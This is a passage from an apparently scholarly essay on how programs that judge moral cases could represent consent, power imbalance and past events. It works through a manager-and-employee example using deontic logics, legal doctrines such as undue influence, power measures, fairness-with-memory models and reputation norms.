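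Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, give a logic from October 2025 that can express some of these limits. STIT stands for "see to it that", and [a]φ means that agent a sees to it that φ. X means "at the next moment", ◇ means "it is possible that", and O_a means that a ought to bring something about. Rong and Ding approximate a's power to bring about φ as

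◇[a]Xφ

In their example, b has offered to sell a phone to a. By accepting, a can see to it that at the next moment a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. The ◇ is there because having a power is different from using it, and the X because, in this logic, what people ought to do at a given moment doesn't depend on what anyone does at that moment. Lee's yes can therefore create a duty only from the next moment on.

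Rong and Ding point out that ◇ stands for what is physically possible, but Hohfeld distinguished the legal power to change a duty from the physical power to perform the act that changes it. They suggest an alternative formula meaning that, now and always, if a does a certain thing, a certain duty follows. This formula is closer to a rule about what counts as consent.

Rong and Ding also prove that a program can always determine whether a formula is valid in their logic, which no program can do for every formula in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus. They achieve this with a simpler language, which cannot express "anyone who refuses loses shifts". The logic records who has a duty but not to whom they owe it. Rong and Ding leave this out because adding it would be technically trivial unless someone also worked out how a person's duties to different people combine. But consent needs it,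 since Lee can release Dana only from duties she owes him.

The operator U, "until", is useful for representing withdrawal. U(φ, ψ) means that φ holds at every moment until ψ does. If φ is "Dana may show the message" and ψ is "Lee withdraws permission", the formula implies that Lee will eventually withdraw permission. A designer has to add the alternative that he never does and the permission lasts forever. The designer also needs a rule that restores Dana's duty after Lee withdraws, because U does not constrain what happens next.

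Lee can normally withdraw a permission by himself, but if he promised to come in, Dana is normally the one who can release him. A message from him on Friday would therefore end the permission he gave her, but it might not end his duty to come in.

Renzo adds two limits on withdrawal. People can't revoke consent to something that has already happened, because others would then have no way to stay within it. They also can't revoke it secretly while deliberately leading the other person to think it still stands. If Lee changes his mind about the message but keeps assuring Dana that she can show it, he loses his claim against her showing it. So even on a mental view of consent, the program needs a record of what Lee told Dana.

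### Conditions and defeaters

A program that treats Lee's yes as an update needs a rule for when the update works. Hart argued in *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, his 1949 essay on defeasibility, that positive conditions alone can't determine when a contract is valid, because they always need an "unless" followed by exceptions. These include fraud, duress, undue influence and drunkenness, and courts can add to the list.

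Textbooks said that consent to a contract must be "true, full and free". Hart accepts this only as shorthand for the defences. He thinks it misleads people into looking for a mental ingredient that every valid contract contains and that fraud or duress shows to be missing. The defences have too little in common to reveal the absence of a single ingredient. Fraud affects what people know, duress puts pressure on them, and drunkenness may affect both their knowledge and their will. On Hart's view, calling Lee's yes unfree means that something like the threat to his shifts was present, not that the yes lacked some inner freedom.

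Hart later disowned the essay, which had also made the bolder claim that saying "he did it" mainly holds someone responsible and only secondarily describes what happened. Peter Geach attacked this claim in 1960, arguing that people can use a description without applying it to anyone. For instance, saying "if Lee consented, he ought to come in" doesn't hold Lee responsible for anything. A program constantly uses predicates inside conditions like this, so it needs Geach's distinction. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Hart gave up the essay too quickly. The claim about "unless" doesn't depend on the bolder one, and Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that even Hart's critics found it the most agreeable part.

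The computer scientist Munindar Singh takes the opposite approach in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) and lists nine criteria that valid consent has to meet. He complains that AI researchers have treated consent as a bare label that a program cannot reason about. He groups the criteria under three standards of validity from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: objective, subjective and practical. The last column of the table applies them to Lee.

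| Standard | Criterion | Lee's yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Others can observe the consent | met |
| Objective | Nobody coerces the consenter | doubtful |
| Subjective | The consenter's beliefs are true and complete | unknown |
| Subjective | The consenter is mentally fit | probably met |
| Subjective | The consenter has the right beliefs and intentions | unknown |
| Subjective | The consenter is paying attention | unknown |
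| Practical | The consent meets statutory criteria, such as age | unknown |
| Practical | The consentee does not subjugate the consenter | doubtful |
| Practical | The consentee does not mislead the consenter | unknown |

Singh lists subjugation separately from coercion, so consent could fail because of the relationship even if nobody made a threat. This is a real advance on a form with no entry for power. But "subjugated" is hard to apply to Lee. If control over someone's shifts is enough, no employee can validly agree to anything a manager asks, including well-paid overtime. If it takes more than that, the encoder has to decide how much more. (The law has rules that presume pressure in some unequal relationships, whereas Singh offers only the criterion.)

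Singh's criteria and Hart's defeaters can cover the same conditions and still produce different verdicts when the record is incomplete. If nobody has told the encoder whether Dana misled Lee, a program that must establish all nine criteria can't conclude that Lee's consent was valid, while a program that follows Hart will treat it as valid until someone alleges deception. Hart's default seems reasonable for borrowing a pen and reckless for surgery, so a designer probably shouldn't use the same default for every case.

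### Lee's yes in three encodings

Here are three ways to encode Lee's yes when judging his absence:

- **Fact.** Agreed(Lee) = 1, and anyone who agreed and stays away acts wrongly.
- **Update.** Lee's yes creates a duty to Dana to come in on the fifth Saturday. He acts wrongly if he stays away while that duty holds.
- **Update with defeaters.** The same, except that the yes creates no duty if a defeater such as fraud or a threat is present.

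| What happened before Lee stayed away | Fact | Update | Update with defeaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He agreed freely | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| He agreed freely, and Dana released him on Friday | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| He had agreed only to the fourth Saturday | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| He agreed knowing that a colleague who refused had lost shifts | wrong | wrong | not wrong |

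"Not wrong" means only that Lee broke no duty that his yes created. He might still have owed Dana a warning, since she was counting on him for the $900 order.

The bottom row is Lee's actual case, and only the encoding with defeaters excuses him. An update alone represents the order of events better, but it gives a yes given under threat the same effect as one given freely.

A designer could reproduce the second column without updates by adding conditions to the rule about facts, such as "unless Dana has released him". Dong and Roy prove that any statement about the result of an update in their logic translates into a statement about the situation before it. The translations are so complicated that they doubt that anyone can learn much from them. The main weakness of the first encoding is therefore that its single entry doesn't record who agreed to what, and when.

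The third encoding may also be too simple, because it treats a yes given under threat as if Lee had never said it. Open Casebook's *Defenses* explains that contract law instead treats a contract made under duress as voidable, not void, so the threatened party can ask a court to cancel it or choose to keep it. If Dana had promised Lee a paid day off in return for the Saturday, he could hold her to that promise, which he couldn't do if the agreement were void.

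To represent this, a program would give Lee both the duty and the power to end it. That could change the verdict in the bottom row back to "wrong", because Lee gave no notice and so arguably hadn't used his power by Saturday. It seems harsh to demand notice from someone who is afraid of the person he would have to notify. A designer who agrees could let Lee end the duty by staying away, but that is a moral decision, since the logic allows either rule.

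### When consent leaves something owed

The father's silent decision is a problem for a yes-or-no entry even if everyone accepts the mental view. Renzo thinks the father does waive his claim, so his son is not a thief. But people normally use consent to guide what others do, and the father only adjusted his decision to what his son was about to do anyway. Renzo calls this defective consent. The son still has good reason, and perhaps a duty, to apologise, explain himself or even return the money, although the father no longer has a claim to any of this.

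Renzo finds the same pattern in other normative powers. A victim can forgive someone who hasn't repented, and the wrongdoer still ought to repent. A general who sees that his soldiers are about to charge can hurriedly order them to do it. The order is binding, but the soldiers should have waited for it.

Some philosophers would say that the father has merely forgiven his son in advance. Renzo replies that forgiveness gives up a complaint about a wrong, whereas the father wants to stop the wrong from happening. Alexander could explain the apology differently, because he separates wrongdoing from culpability. On his view, it is wrong to act without real consent and culpable to act without believing that there is consent. The son would then be culpable, and so have reason to apologize, without having wronged his father in this respect.

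Renzo replies by supposing that the son needs the money to prevent a tragedy. The son is then no longer culpable, but he still seems to owe at least an explanation. That is plausible, but perhaps anyone who takes money without asking owes the owner an explanation. If so, the son would owe one whatever his father had secretly decided.

Setting Consented to either 1 or 0 is misleading. With 1, the program will infer that the son owes nothing, and with 0, it will treat him as a thief. The program needs one entry for whether the father still has a claim and another for what the son ought to do now. Dong and Roy's logic can record that the son no longer owes his father a duty to leave the money alone, but it can't express a duty to apologise that nobody can claim, because all its duties are owed to someone. Rong and Ding's logic can express that duty, but it can't record who no longer has a claim.

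Similarly, suppose that at Dana's workplace, Lee sees her pick up his unlocked phone and silently decides that she may read his messages. On Renzo's view, she doesn't violate his consent by reading them, but she should apologise for not asking. Munir and colleagues' form has an entry for whether she apologised, but not for whether she owed an apology.

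## Can power asymmetry be recorded as one more fact?

Suppose no colleague had ever lost shifts and Dana had never threatened anyone. She would still set Lee's shifts, and he might agree to the fifth Saturday because he worries about what would happen if he refused. Fraud and duress don't cover this case. Adding a fifth predicate, HasPower(Dana), to Munir and colleagues' form would record a true fact, but a program could do very little with it.

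### Power used, power held and power without a check

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In his example, a student called Jones has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 percent, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Similarly, suppose Lee never volunteers to work an unpaid Saturday, but agrees 5 percent of the time when a colleague asks and 90 percent of the time when Dana asks. The colleague's power over him in this matter is 0.05 and Dana's is 0.90.

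M does not distinguish a threat from a good argument, since either can raise the probability. It can also miss power that shapes what people want, a kind of power the sociologist Steven Lukes emphasised in 1974. If Dana had convinced her staff that decent workers give up their Saturdays, Lee would offer to come in without being asked. Asking him would then change nothing, so M would be 0.

The philosopher Philip Pettit is more interested in power that nobody uses. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that someone interferes with a choice by removing or replacing an option, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice when someone else could interfere with it more or less at will. His example is a worker who can speak out about politics only because her employer, who could fire her for it, chooses not to.

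These ideas give three different predicates:

| Situation | Power used | Power held | Held without check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana cuts Lee's shifts because he refused, and nobody can overrule her | yes | yes | yes |
| Dana could do this but never has | no | yes | yes |
| Dana could do this, but staff can appeal to a panel that reliably reverses unfair cuts | no | yes | no |

What counts as a check is also disputed. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes power that is unconstrained, power that the people subject to it do not control, and power that is not forced to track their interests. If the owner makes Dana assign shifts by seniority, her power is constrained, but her staff still don't control it, and the rule may not serve newcomers' interests. An encoder would have to know which of these the designer meant by "unchecked".

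*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that defining domination as a capacity to interfere either makes it far too broad, since any strong stranger on a dark street could interfere with Lee, or reduces it to actual interference. Pettit's definition also creates a difficulty for a program that has to identify who acted wrongly. If Dana holds unchecked power and never misuses it, Lee may have a complaint about how the workplace is run but none about anything Dana did.

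### Over whom, and over what

Like the one-place entry for harm, HasPower(Dana) doesn't name the other person. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures one person's power over another by degree (how large and robust the effects are), scope (how much of the other person's life they cover) and concentration (how many people are subject to it). The relation therefore needs places for both people, a domain and an amount, as in Power(Dana, Lee, shifts, high). It needs the domain because Dana may have no power over other parts of Lee's life, such as where Lee lives.

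Two people can also have power over each other. On the fifth Saturday, Lee could cost Dana a $900 order by staying in bed. Dahl doubts that any valid scale would allow a system to subtract Lee's power from Dana's and record the difference. He can get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl sees no way to say which has more power without an arbitrary decision about how to compare the two.

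Subtracting one person's power from another's could also hide a dependence that matters. Suppose two managers can each ruin the other's schedule on a whim. Their power is equal, but each depends on the other's goodwill. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, notes that many philosophers define domination as unconstrained power and also regard it as a kind of unjust inequality. Under that definition, the two managers dominate each other even though neither has more power.

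### What power does to the other facts

Even a carefully defined relation would not specify how the program should use facts about power. Power seldom settles a verdict alone. If Dana accidentally backs her car into Lee's fence, her control of the rota has no obvious bearing on how wrong that was. Power matters because it changes how other facts affect the verdict.

Silence is the easiest case to put in numbers. Lee worked four unpaid Saturdays without complaining, and someone might infer that he didn't mind. Suppose half of all workers in his position mind, and 95 percent of those who don't mind say nothing. Of those who do mind, perhaps only 20 percent would keep quiet among equals, but 90 percent would under a manager who controls their shifts.

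| | Silent and don't mind, per 200 workers | Silent and mind | Share of silent workers who don't mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Among equals | 95 | 20 | 95/115 = 83% |
| Under the manager | 95 | 90 | 95/185 = 51% |

Silence among equals is fairly good evidence that someone doesn't mind, but under the manager it is almost useless as evidence. The manager's power alone is no guide to whether a worker minds, since half the workers mind in both rows. In *Breaking the silence*, a 2026 study of workplace mistreatment, one employee describes a case of such silence. A supervisor shouts in front of others, and the employee can't answer back because the supervisor controls the employee's appraisal.

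Consent changes in a similar way. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* reports two laboratory experiments that compared telling people they could refuse a request with giving them words to refuse it. Those who received the words felt freer to decide, so the same yes can be more or less voluntary depending on how easy it is to say no. Lee might apologize out of remorse or to protect his shifts. The posting may do more harm coming from Dana than from a colleague, because staff who depend on her may not dare to object.

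A fifth entry in Munir and colleagues' system could not represent any of this, because the votes are separate and the result for power could not change the result for harm. A longer decision table could combine the two results, but its rules would receive only "harm: yes, power: yes" for both the fence and the posting. Alcaraz and colleagues' amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters fit better, because a designer can attach power separately to Lee's silence, his yes and the harm to him.

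### How people judge wrongs within relationships

Psychologists have some evidence that ordinary moral judgement works like this. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) first asked 423 Americans to rate, from −100 to 100, whether 20 common relationships ought to involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy or mating. The relationship between boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care. Another 1,320 people then each judged the same 12 everyday acts, such as walking away from someone who is crying, within one of ten relationships.

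The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgements. A model that combined these expectations with how unusual each act was and how specifically it damaged one function of the relationship explained 63 percent of the variance in mean judgements. Expectations alone explained 30 percent, and unusualness alone explained 8 percent. How close, interdependent or genetically related the two people were did not predict the judgements.

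The study offers less evidence about bosses who abuse their power, because the researchers chose the acts that undermine hierarchy by imagining the actor as the subordinate. A typical item was an employee refusing a reasonable order. Hierarchy was also the function on which participants disagreed most. Participants tended to judge violations of hierarchy similarly in relationships with similar expectations about it, but the correlation was weak. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) lowers it from 0.31 to 0.29, with a p-value of 0.05.

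In a newer study, *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine being wronged by someone with authority over them (a parent or superior) or by a colleague or salesperson. In one example, the person gave them half the pay for 80 percent of the work. A sample of 454 Chinese adults judged wrongs by salespeople worst and wrongs by parents least bad, with no other significant differences. A sample of 236 Chinese students judged wrongs by superiors worst, but the average rating was 5.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.37 for parents. In a comparison of 301 Chinese and 273 American participants, wrongs by salespeople were again judged worst.

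So there is no sign of a fixed penalty for being someone's superior. In the student sample, the effect of the relationship depended on whether the wrong concerned care, fairness, loyalty, respect or purity. This interaction was larger than the effect of the relationship alone (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.14 against 0.077). Power may still matter a great deal for some wrongs, such as harassment. *Himpathy and status* cites earlier findings that people judge harassment more harshly when the harasser has power over the target.

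### Four ways to write power down

A designer who accepts that power modifies other facts still needs a test for when it is present. The simplest test is a fixed list of relationships. *Contributions From Psychology to Effectively Use, and Achieving Sexual Consent* applies this test to professors and students, arguing that the professor's institutional power means consent "could not be asked nor given". A list works well for guard and prisoner, where the power is nearly total. But a rule for professors and students might also cover a chemistry professor and a retired judge taking evening classes in history, though the professor has little power over the judge. It would miss the power of a famous alumnus whose recommendation every student wants.

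English law uses a list of relationships for a narrower purpose. The doctrine of undue influence lets people escape gifts and contracts that someone obtained by abusing influence over them. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Courts presume that a parent has influence over a child, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient, and no evidence can rebut that presumption. Husband and wife are not on the list, because it is not strange for a wife to make her husband a large gift.

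A relationship's place on the list establishes only that the influence existed, and people in unlisted relationships can prove influence from the facts. *Defendant-Sided Unjust Factors* (Sheehan, 2016) discusses a frail man named Hammond, who gave about £300,000 of investments to Osborn. Osborn had been helping him for eighteen months, but no list would include "helper". In *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (Maitland Chambers, 2013), a daughter influenced her increasingly dependent mother, whereas the list covers parents' influence over their children.

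Both cases turned on a presumption that shifts the burden of proof. The complainant has to show two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or he had gained ascendancy over her.
2. Their relationship does not readily explain the transaction.

The other party must then produce evidence that he did not abuse his influence. The second condition keeps everyday dealings out of court. Without it, as Lord Nicholls pointed out in the main opinion, a child's birthday present to a parent would be suspect. A deal that is worse for the vulnerable person needs a better explanation.

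This presumption seems the most promising model for a program, because it fits the defeasible rules designers already have. But an honest helper may lose a sincere gift because the only witness has died, and someone pressured to accept an ordinary-looking deal gets no help from the presumption and has to prove the abuse directly. The rule also assumes that both sides can give evidence. In one nineteenth-century case, a father who had persuaded his children to mortgage their inheritance did not appear in court, and the children won. On r/AmItheAsshole, the other party is nearly always absent, so a program that shifted the burden to them would decide against people who never had a chance to reply.

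Undue influence also leaves open whether anyone did wrong. Sheehan says that the court in Hammond's case held that Osborn need not have been at fault, but that a later court apparently required fault. So Lee's yes might not bind him even if Dana did nothing wrong by asking.

An open standard avoids the need for a list. For example, according to Recital 43 in the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, consent should not be the legal ground for processing someone's data where there is a "clear imbalance" between that person and the organisation, especially if the organisation is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board added in its 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's requests, but it made an exception for a film crew in an office where anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk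 elsewhere. A fixed list would miss that exception. But like Singh's criterion of subjugation, "clear" has no threshold, so one encoder may include every boss and another only those who have made threats.

The remaining approach is to measure dependence by what it would cost someone to leave. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, which grows with how much A wants what B controls and shrinks as A's alternatives improve. A crude version is

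dependence = value of staying − value of the best alternative.

If Lee earns $600 a week and could earn $400 elsewhere, his dependence on Dana is $200 a week. If replacing him would cost her $50 a week, her dependence on him is $50 a week. Recording both figures shows who has power over whom and how much, even when each has some power over the other.

But a footballer who earns $100,000 a week and could get $50,000 elsewhere would count as 250 times more dependent than Lee. The measure would probably miss Hammond, who had money to pay another helper but trusted this one. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* objects more broadly that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave a particular firm. If every café in town expects unpaid Saturdays, being able to change cafés doesn't help Lee much.

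### Lee's yes under two of the tests

We can assess Lee's agreement using both the presumption, which is borrowed from property and contract law, and the exit measure. We will assume that agreement is doubtful under the exit measure whenever leaving would cost more than $100 a week, and we will leave out the colleague's lost shifts for now.

| What Lee agreed to | Alternative job | Presumption | Exit measure |
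| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth unpaid Saturday | $400 a week | doubtful unless Dana explains it | doubtful |
| A fifth unpaid Saturday | $600 a week | doubtful unless Dana explains it | binding |
| One Saturday at double pay | $400 a week | binding unless Lee proves pressure | doubtful |

The bottom row counts against the exit measure, which casts doubt on an attractive offer just because Lee needs the job. The middle row is less clear. Someone who could leave on Monday and still gives up a fifth Saturday may really be willing, or he may like his colleagues and put up with Dana.

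Putting the colleague back makes it harder for Dana to rebut the presumption. She might still succeed if the colleague lost shifts only because the business closed for repairs. The exit measure doesn't change, because it compares jobs and doesn't count what Dana did to someone else.

Neither test applies directly to the private messages, because Lee never agreed to let Dana post them. To account for Dana's power there, the program needs a rule about harm, such as one that gives more weight to a humiliation when the audience depends on the person who caused it.

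### Weighting people by what they stand to lose

Another way to deal with unequal power is to give more say to people with more at stake. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, makes this proposal for any system in which several agents have to coordinate. Each affected person i has a stake s_i, and a decision is legitimate when

total stake of those who consent ≥ θ × total stake of everyone affected,

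where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose Lee's stake in his private messages is 10, Dana's stake in posting them is 3, and 30 curious colleagues have 0.1 each. Everyone except Lee consents. They hold 6 of the 16 units, or 37.5 percent, so the posting fails a threshold of one half. But with 150 curious colleagues, the consenters would hold 18 of 28 units, or 64 percent, and the posting would pass. Hooker and Kim's shareholders outvoted an innocent manager in the same way.

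The January 2026 version left θ open and presented the axiom as a description of how systems behave. In a revision that August, Farzulla called the axiom a moral principle and set θ to 1. This protects Lee, but it also means that stakes determine only who counts as affected. The consenters must hold the entire stake, so everyone with any stake has to consent, and a stake of 0.1 gives as strong a veto as a stake of 10.

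Farzulla acknowledges that the rule leaves much unsettled. People can exaggerate their stakes, and stakes of different kinds may have no common unit. A recorded yes doesn't show that the person was free from coercion or had acceptable options, but Lee's yes to Saturday would still count in full. The rule gives him a larger share of the say but doesn't account for whether he could safely use it.

The January version suggested observing friction, meaning resistance such as protest, exit or noncompliance, to avoid disputes about whether consent is genuine. It predicted friction from stakes, information loss and how far the parties' aims align. In later tests on simulated agents, that formula predicted coordination failures less accurately than a model that estimated the effects separately. Even with a better formula, unequal power is a problem for this approach. Lee's first four Saturdays produced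 no friction, and repression and dependence can hide opposition, as Farzulla acknowledges in the revision.

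## How much of the past does a verdict need?

Lee had already worked four unpaid Saturdays when Dana asked for a fifth. A program that judges only the present state takes no account of those weeks unless they left some trace in it. Its verdict has the form

verdict(s1, a1, s2, a2, …, sn) = g(sn),

where each s is a state of affairs, each a is an act, and g is a rule that uses only the last state. Two cases with the same present facts therefore get the same verdict, however they arose. Suppose Lee now has $50 that Dana had this morning. She may have paid it to him, lent it or given it, or he may have taken it from her desk. If the state records only who has the money, g treats wages and theft alike.

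### Duties and property with a history

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) based three of his seven duties on earlier acts: fidelity on a promise, reparation on a wrong and gratitude on a favor. He thought that people who keep a promise out of duty think "much more of the past than of the future". He imagined a choice between keeping a promise and helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, where both acts would do equal good. He would not hesitate to keep the promise, but under a theory that counts only the good produced, both acts would be equally right. He objected that such a theory misses the "highly personal character of duty", because it treats who receives the good as irrelevant.

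A defender of present-state rules can reply by adding debts to the state. If the program records a debt as Owes(Lee, Dana, $50), it doesn't also have to store the loan that created it, and it deletes the entry when Lee repays. Permissions can be entries too, deleted when they expire or Lee withdraws them. So Ross's duties don't require a program to store the whole past. But someone has to decide in advance which events create an entry and what information it keeps.

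Robert Nozick applied a similar idea to property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that the justice of holdings depends on how people came by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* contrasts this historical doctrine with end-state and patterned ones. Under an end-state principle, justice depends on who has what now, while a patterned principle requires holdings to follow some feature such as need or merit. If a million fans each freely pay 25 cents to watch a basketball star, he ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick saw no injustice in that, though the same distribution would be unjust if the star had picked their pockets.

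Nozick's theory also requires people to rectify past injustices, which means knowing what they were and what would have happened without them. Nobody has that information for a whole society. As a rough substitute, Nozick considered favoring the worst-off group, because its members are the most likely to descend from victims. That is an end-state principle, so even the best-known historical theory may have to judge by the present distribution when the history is missing.

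### What someone owes after a breach

Lee's duty to warn Dana if he isn't coming in is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only if someone has broken another. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, work through a version of Roderick Chisholm's well-known puzzle about such obligations:

1. The manager ought to review the budget.
2. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
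3. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.

Suppose she does not review it. On one natural reading, the first two lines imply in standard deontic logic that she ought to submit the budget, and the third implies that she ought not to.

Piazza and Sabatini avoid the contradiction by treating each line as a default, which applies when its condition holds unless something blocks it. The second line requires the fact that the manager reviewed the budget, so it never applies. They also block any obligation that the known facts contradict. Given no assumption about what she does, the program can derive the duty to review the budget. Given the assumption that she does not review it, the program derives the duty not to submit it. The program cannot combine the two into a duty to review the budget and not submit it.

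This approach gives sensible advice after a breach, but judging the manager also requires identifying the breach itself. Once the program assumes that she did not review the budget, it can no longer derive her duty to review it. It has to keep the duty it derived earlier and compare it with what she did. It also needs dates, which the example lacks, because a manager who is merely late can still do the review.

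### Fairness over repeated decisions

The order of events can matter even when the final shares are equal. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The table shows each country's running total of doses.

| Month | A first, then B | Gap | Equal shipments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
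| 1 | A 20,000, B 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 each | 0 |
| 2 | A 40,000, B 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 each | 0 |
| 3 | A 40,000, B 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 each | 0 |
| 4 | 40,000 each | 0 | 40,000 each | 0 |

Long-term fairness considers only the end, so it rates the two plans the same. Periodic fairness requires a check at regular intervals, anytime fairness at every step, and bounded fairness whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses. Adding up the monthly gaps gives 80,000 for the first plan and 0 for the second. A single figure for the gap still doesn't show who was behind, which a designer needs to know to let an advantage for A this year make up for one for B last year.

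Alamdari and colleagues call fairness of this kind non-Markovian, because it depends on the history and not only on the current state. The remedy is to add a memory m to the state and update it after each act:

new m = μ(old m, act, new state).

They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how each person is doing takes only finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the value from the history. The question "Has Lee worked at least four unpaid Saturdays?" meets both conditions, because the machine needs only five states: none, one, two, three, and four or more. An exact count with no upper limit does not, although few real systems would run long enough for this to matter.

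Long histories also make learning harder. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let the past fade instead. Their program keeps a running total Z of what each person has received:

new Z = γ × old Z + latest benefit,

where γ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the program forgets everything, and at 1 it remembers everything. If no single benefit exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, Z never exceeds 10, however long the program runs. (It can still take infinitely many values below 10, so the program has to round.) In their experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with fading memory but failed with perfect recall as the tasks grew longer.

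Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason for forgetting. If Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and Bob then joins, perfect recall may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice never took anything from him. Forgetting seems right for sharing out new resources, but not for debts. By the fifth Saturday, Lee's four earlier ones count as 3.1 Saturdays if γ is 0.9 and as 0.94 if γ is 0.5. If Dana owes him wages for those days, the amount should not shrink because she has been slow to pay. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people forgive old wrongs more readily, but a formula based on time alone discounts a wrong by the same amount whether the wrongdoer apologised or just waited.

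### A whole past in one bit

The strongest case for compressing the past comes from models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Each person has a reputation that is either good or bad. After every encounter, an observer updates it using a social norm and forgets everything else about the encounter. People then decide whether to help by following a strategy based on reputations.

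Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 pairs of strategy and norm in the donation game, where one player can pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. Only eight pairs both kept cooperation high and resisted every rival strategy. The norms of these "leading eight" agree on five of the eight possible judgements:

| Person judged | Partner | If the person helps | If the person refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
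| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | varies | good |
| Bad | Bad | varies | varies |

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) have since tested whether such rules work beyond the donation game. Their much larger search, reported in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, covered 1,048,576 pairs in three kinds of dilemma. In prisoner's dilemmas, a player always does better by refusing. In snowdrift games, a player does better by helping someone who refuses, and in stag hunts, by doing whatever the other player does.

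A group of 1,024 pairs stood out as highly cooperative and stable. In all of them, people in good standing help the good and refuse the bad. Their norms are also consistent, meaning that if the partner follows the strategy, the norm rates a person good exactly when that person also follows the strategy. Only two of the leading eight have consistent norms.

Peña and colleagues also prove a stricter result for systems in which nearly everyone cooperates and has a good reputation. They assume that people always give help when they intend to, and that observers' mistakes become vanishingly rare. Under those conditions, a system is stable in all three kinds of dilemma if and only if its norm is consistent and its strategy is both discriminating and contrite. Contrite people help everyone while their own standing is bad. This leaves 256 systems, including just one of the leading eight.

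A snowdrift game shows why contrition matters. Suppose two people in bad standing meet, and each can help or refuse. If both help, each gets 0.9. If only one helps, the helper gets 0.7 and the other gets 1. If both refuse, each gets 0.

- In a population without contrition, they refuse each other, which its norm approves, and cooperate in their next encounters. Each gets 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. A contrite newcomer helps, which the norm condemns, and so stays in bad standing. The next partner therefore refuses too, but the newcomer still gets 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Contrition spreads.
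- In a contrite population, they help each other and regain good standing, so each gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A newcomer who refuses gets 1 and then, still in bad standing, 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Refusing does not spread.

One bit per person can therefore support stable cooperation without anyone remembering who did what. But a strategy is stable if no rare alternative does better, and it can still treat people unfairly. Under one of the other consistent strategies, people in bad standing refuse to cooperate with anyone, and the norm restores their good standing for doing so. Peña and colleagues compare this strategy to honor cultures, and it is stable in all snowdrift games and stag hunts. The model also assumes that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation, and it gives people no way to single out the person who wronged them.

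Suppose Dana's workplace adopted the contrite system. If Lee let Dana down, he could regain his good name by helping any colleague, because his one-bit reputation doesn't record whom he wronged. Missing ten Saturdays would leave him with the same bad reputation as missing one, and one helpful act would clear it in either case. If paying for the lost order and holding a door open both counted as helping, they would restore his reputation equally.

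The bit accounts for some provocation, since a person in good standing may refuse someone in bad standing. But this also excuses people whom the offender never harmed, and it doesn't excuse a victim whose offender is still in good standing. For example, if only Lee knows that Dana punishes people who refuse her, his absence counts against him. A designer could store who has a complaint against whom, but 30 people would then need 30 × 29 = 870 entries instead of 30, and more to record how often anything happened or whether anyone made amends.

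### Where the story starts

A larger memory helps only with events that someone reports. On r/AmItheAsshole, the poster chooses where the story starts. Dana would probably begin with Lee's promise, and Lee with his first unpaid Saturday.

Munir and colleagues recognise that posters often leave out context to make themselves look better. They think their system partly corrects for this because better-argued comments, which it weights more heavily, tend to point out gaps. In one case that the system changed from NTA to YTA, such comments noticed that the person the poster had called a creep was described as autistic, but that detail was in the post. If the poster never mentions an event, commenters can only guess at it, and GPT-5.1 then turns the guess into a 0 or a 1. Munir and colleagues accept that the solver cannot recover omitted context.

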